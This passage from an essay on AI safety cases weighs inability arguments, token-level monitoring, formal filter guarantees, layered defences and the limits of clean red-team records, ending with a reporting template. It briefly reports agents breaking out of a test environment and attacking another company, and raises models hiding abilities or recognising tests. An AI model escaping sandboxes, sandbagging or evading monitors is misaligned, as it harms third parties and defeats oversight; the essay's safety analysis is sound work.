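If a model were shown to be unable to cause the harm, its safeguards would be unnecessary. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe as one of four kinds of safety argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also separates a case based on inability from one based on measures that control a capable model.

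An inability argument also relies on a null result, because testers give the model dangerous tasks and it fails them. But they can test a version without safeguards, so they don't have to find a way past any, and they can set tasks of increasing difficulty. A model that fails at the second of ten stages is further from being dangerous than one that fails at the ninth, whereas two models that nobody has jailbroken may look the same. The argument still fails if the model is hiding its ability or if users later give it better tools. It also stops being available as models become more capable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, so the company could no longer confidently claim that the model couldn't help with serious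 cyberattacks.

Monitoring reduces the damage when the other evidence is wrong. Help Net Security describes a system at OpenAI that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert might indicate a serious security breach and staff can't rule one out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These times apply to training and to the company's own use of its models, so they don't show how quickly it could stop an attack by a customer.

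Suppose monitoring would prevent 90% of the damage from an unsafe release. The loss ratio then falls from 100 to 10, and with even starting odds, one clean campaign with a 90% detection rate is enough instead of two. If half of the attacks that beat the safeguards also evade the monitor, it prevents only 45% of the damage. The required ratio is then about 0.018, so the developer still needs the second campaign. Monitoring also can't undo every harm, because an attacker who has learned a recipe will still know it. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't monitor or withdraw the copies people run themselves.

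Of these forms of evidence, only formal guarantees can cover every input in a stated set. Suppose a filter always recognises a certain harmful request when it stands alone. Before the model answers, the filter checks the whole prompt, then checks it again with the last 1, 2, and so on up to 20 words removed. Adding up to 20 words to the end of the request cannot hide it, because one of the versions checked is the original request. A red team could not establish this by trying additions one at a time.

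The guarantee does not cover a reworded request, or one with 21 extra words. It also covers only requests that the filter recognises as harmful, and nobody can prove that it recognises every harmful request, because nobody has a mathematical definition of one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and a proof rules out a class of flaws that accounts for a fifth of that chance. The chance of a flaw falls only to 44%. A red team that detects 90% of all serious flaws, and finds none, lowers the chance from 50% to 9%. Proofs are more useful for simple parts of a system, such as the software that keeps a model off the internet, where engineers can define exactly what must not happen.

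### How much weight a clean record can bear

The strongest argument for relying on a clean record starts from layered defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert the company. The company says the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. For release, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with dangerous capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, rather than eliminate it.

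A developer could argue from this that a clean record is sufficient for known risks. Its testers know the attacks and have shown that they can find such flaws, and an attack that exploits a flaw they missed still has to get past the other layers. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one in 1,000. This argument seems right for harms that are fairly common and that the developer can detect and repair, such as a chatbot giving rude or mildly illegal advice.

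A safety case that relies on several layers of defense is weaker when one trick can defeat every layer. Suppose that treating three layers as independent predicts that 0.1% of attacks will succeed, but 2% get past all three for the same reason. The true success rate is then at least 20 times the prediction, and a fourth layer with the same weakness wouldn't stop those attacks. Testing each layer separately can't reveal this, so the red team has to attack the whole system as well.

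For rare catastrophes, Kaur thinks a null result can't be the main evidence of safety, and she wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Skilled red teaming might seem to be an exception, because the table of thresholds requires only six or seven clean campaigns even when an unsafe release is a million times as bad as a delay.

But those campaigns would have to be almost perfectly independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the teams share a blind spot that hides the flaw. A flawed model then passes every campaign at least 1% of the time, so the combined likelihood ratio stays above 0.01 however many campaigns there are. To reach one in a million, the developer would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that the teams had no such blind spot. SIKE's attackers had one for 11 years. It is hard to see what could justify that much confidence about language models,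 which people have studied for much less time and which may recognise when they are being tested.

The two positions are therefore compatible in many cases. A clean record can settle a decision when a mistake would do perhaps 10 or 50 times as much harm as a delay and the developer could correct it. When the harm would be catastrophic and permanent, most of the safety case has to rest on something else, such as evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause it or limits on who can use the model. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

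### What a report should state

Kaur offers a template with 22 entries for reporting a null result. She writes that developers already have the data it requires. They do have the number of prompts, but not the false-alarm rate, which she admits is hard to estimate. Developers rarely report even the easy entries in full. In nine public documents from leading developers, she found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

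The following list adapts her template and adds the points about versions, unpublished findings and independence that matter for red teaming:

- the harm in question, the attacker the developer has in mind, and what would have counted as a failure, with the date on which the developer fixed that definition
- the version tested, the safeguards that were switched on, and any later changes
- the testers' skills, time, tools and access, and whether they adapted their attacks to the model's responses
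- the number of independent trials, counting a campaign as one trial however many prompts it contains, and the number of answers drawn per prompt
- every failure found, including those that the developer dismissed or repaired, and the closest attempts
- the detection rate on a system with a known flaw, what that flaw was, and the false-alarm rate or an upper limit on it
- the highest failure rate compatible with the record, adjusted for prompts that resemble each other
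- results on kinds of attack that the developer kept out of training, and on reworded versions of the same request
- any signs that the model recognised the test, and how this changed its behaviour
- who chose and paid the testers, and who could stop them from publishing
- the likelihood ratio achieved, the ratio required, and the starting odds and costs behind that requirement
- the other evidence that the decision depends on, and what discovery would lead the developer to withdraw the model

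Suppose a developer reports that three separate teams found nothing, and that each had earlier found 18 of 20 planted flaws. If each team's true detection rate is 90% and there are no false alarms, the three clean results have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 required in the first example. But 18 out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate of 68%, which would raise the combined ratio to 0.032 and miss that requirement. A cautious reader would therefore want two more clean campaigns before agreeing to the release, and can work this out only because the developer published how many flaws were planted and how many each team found.
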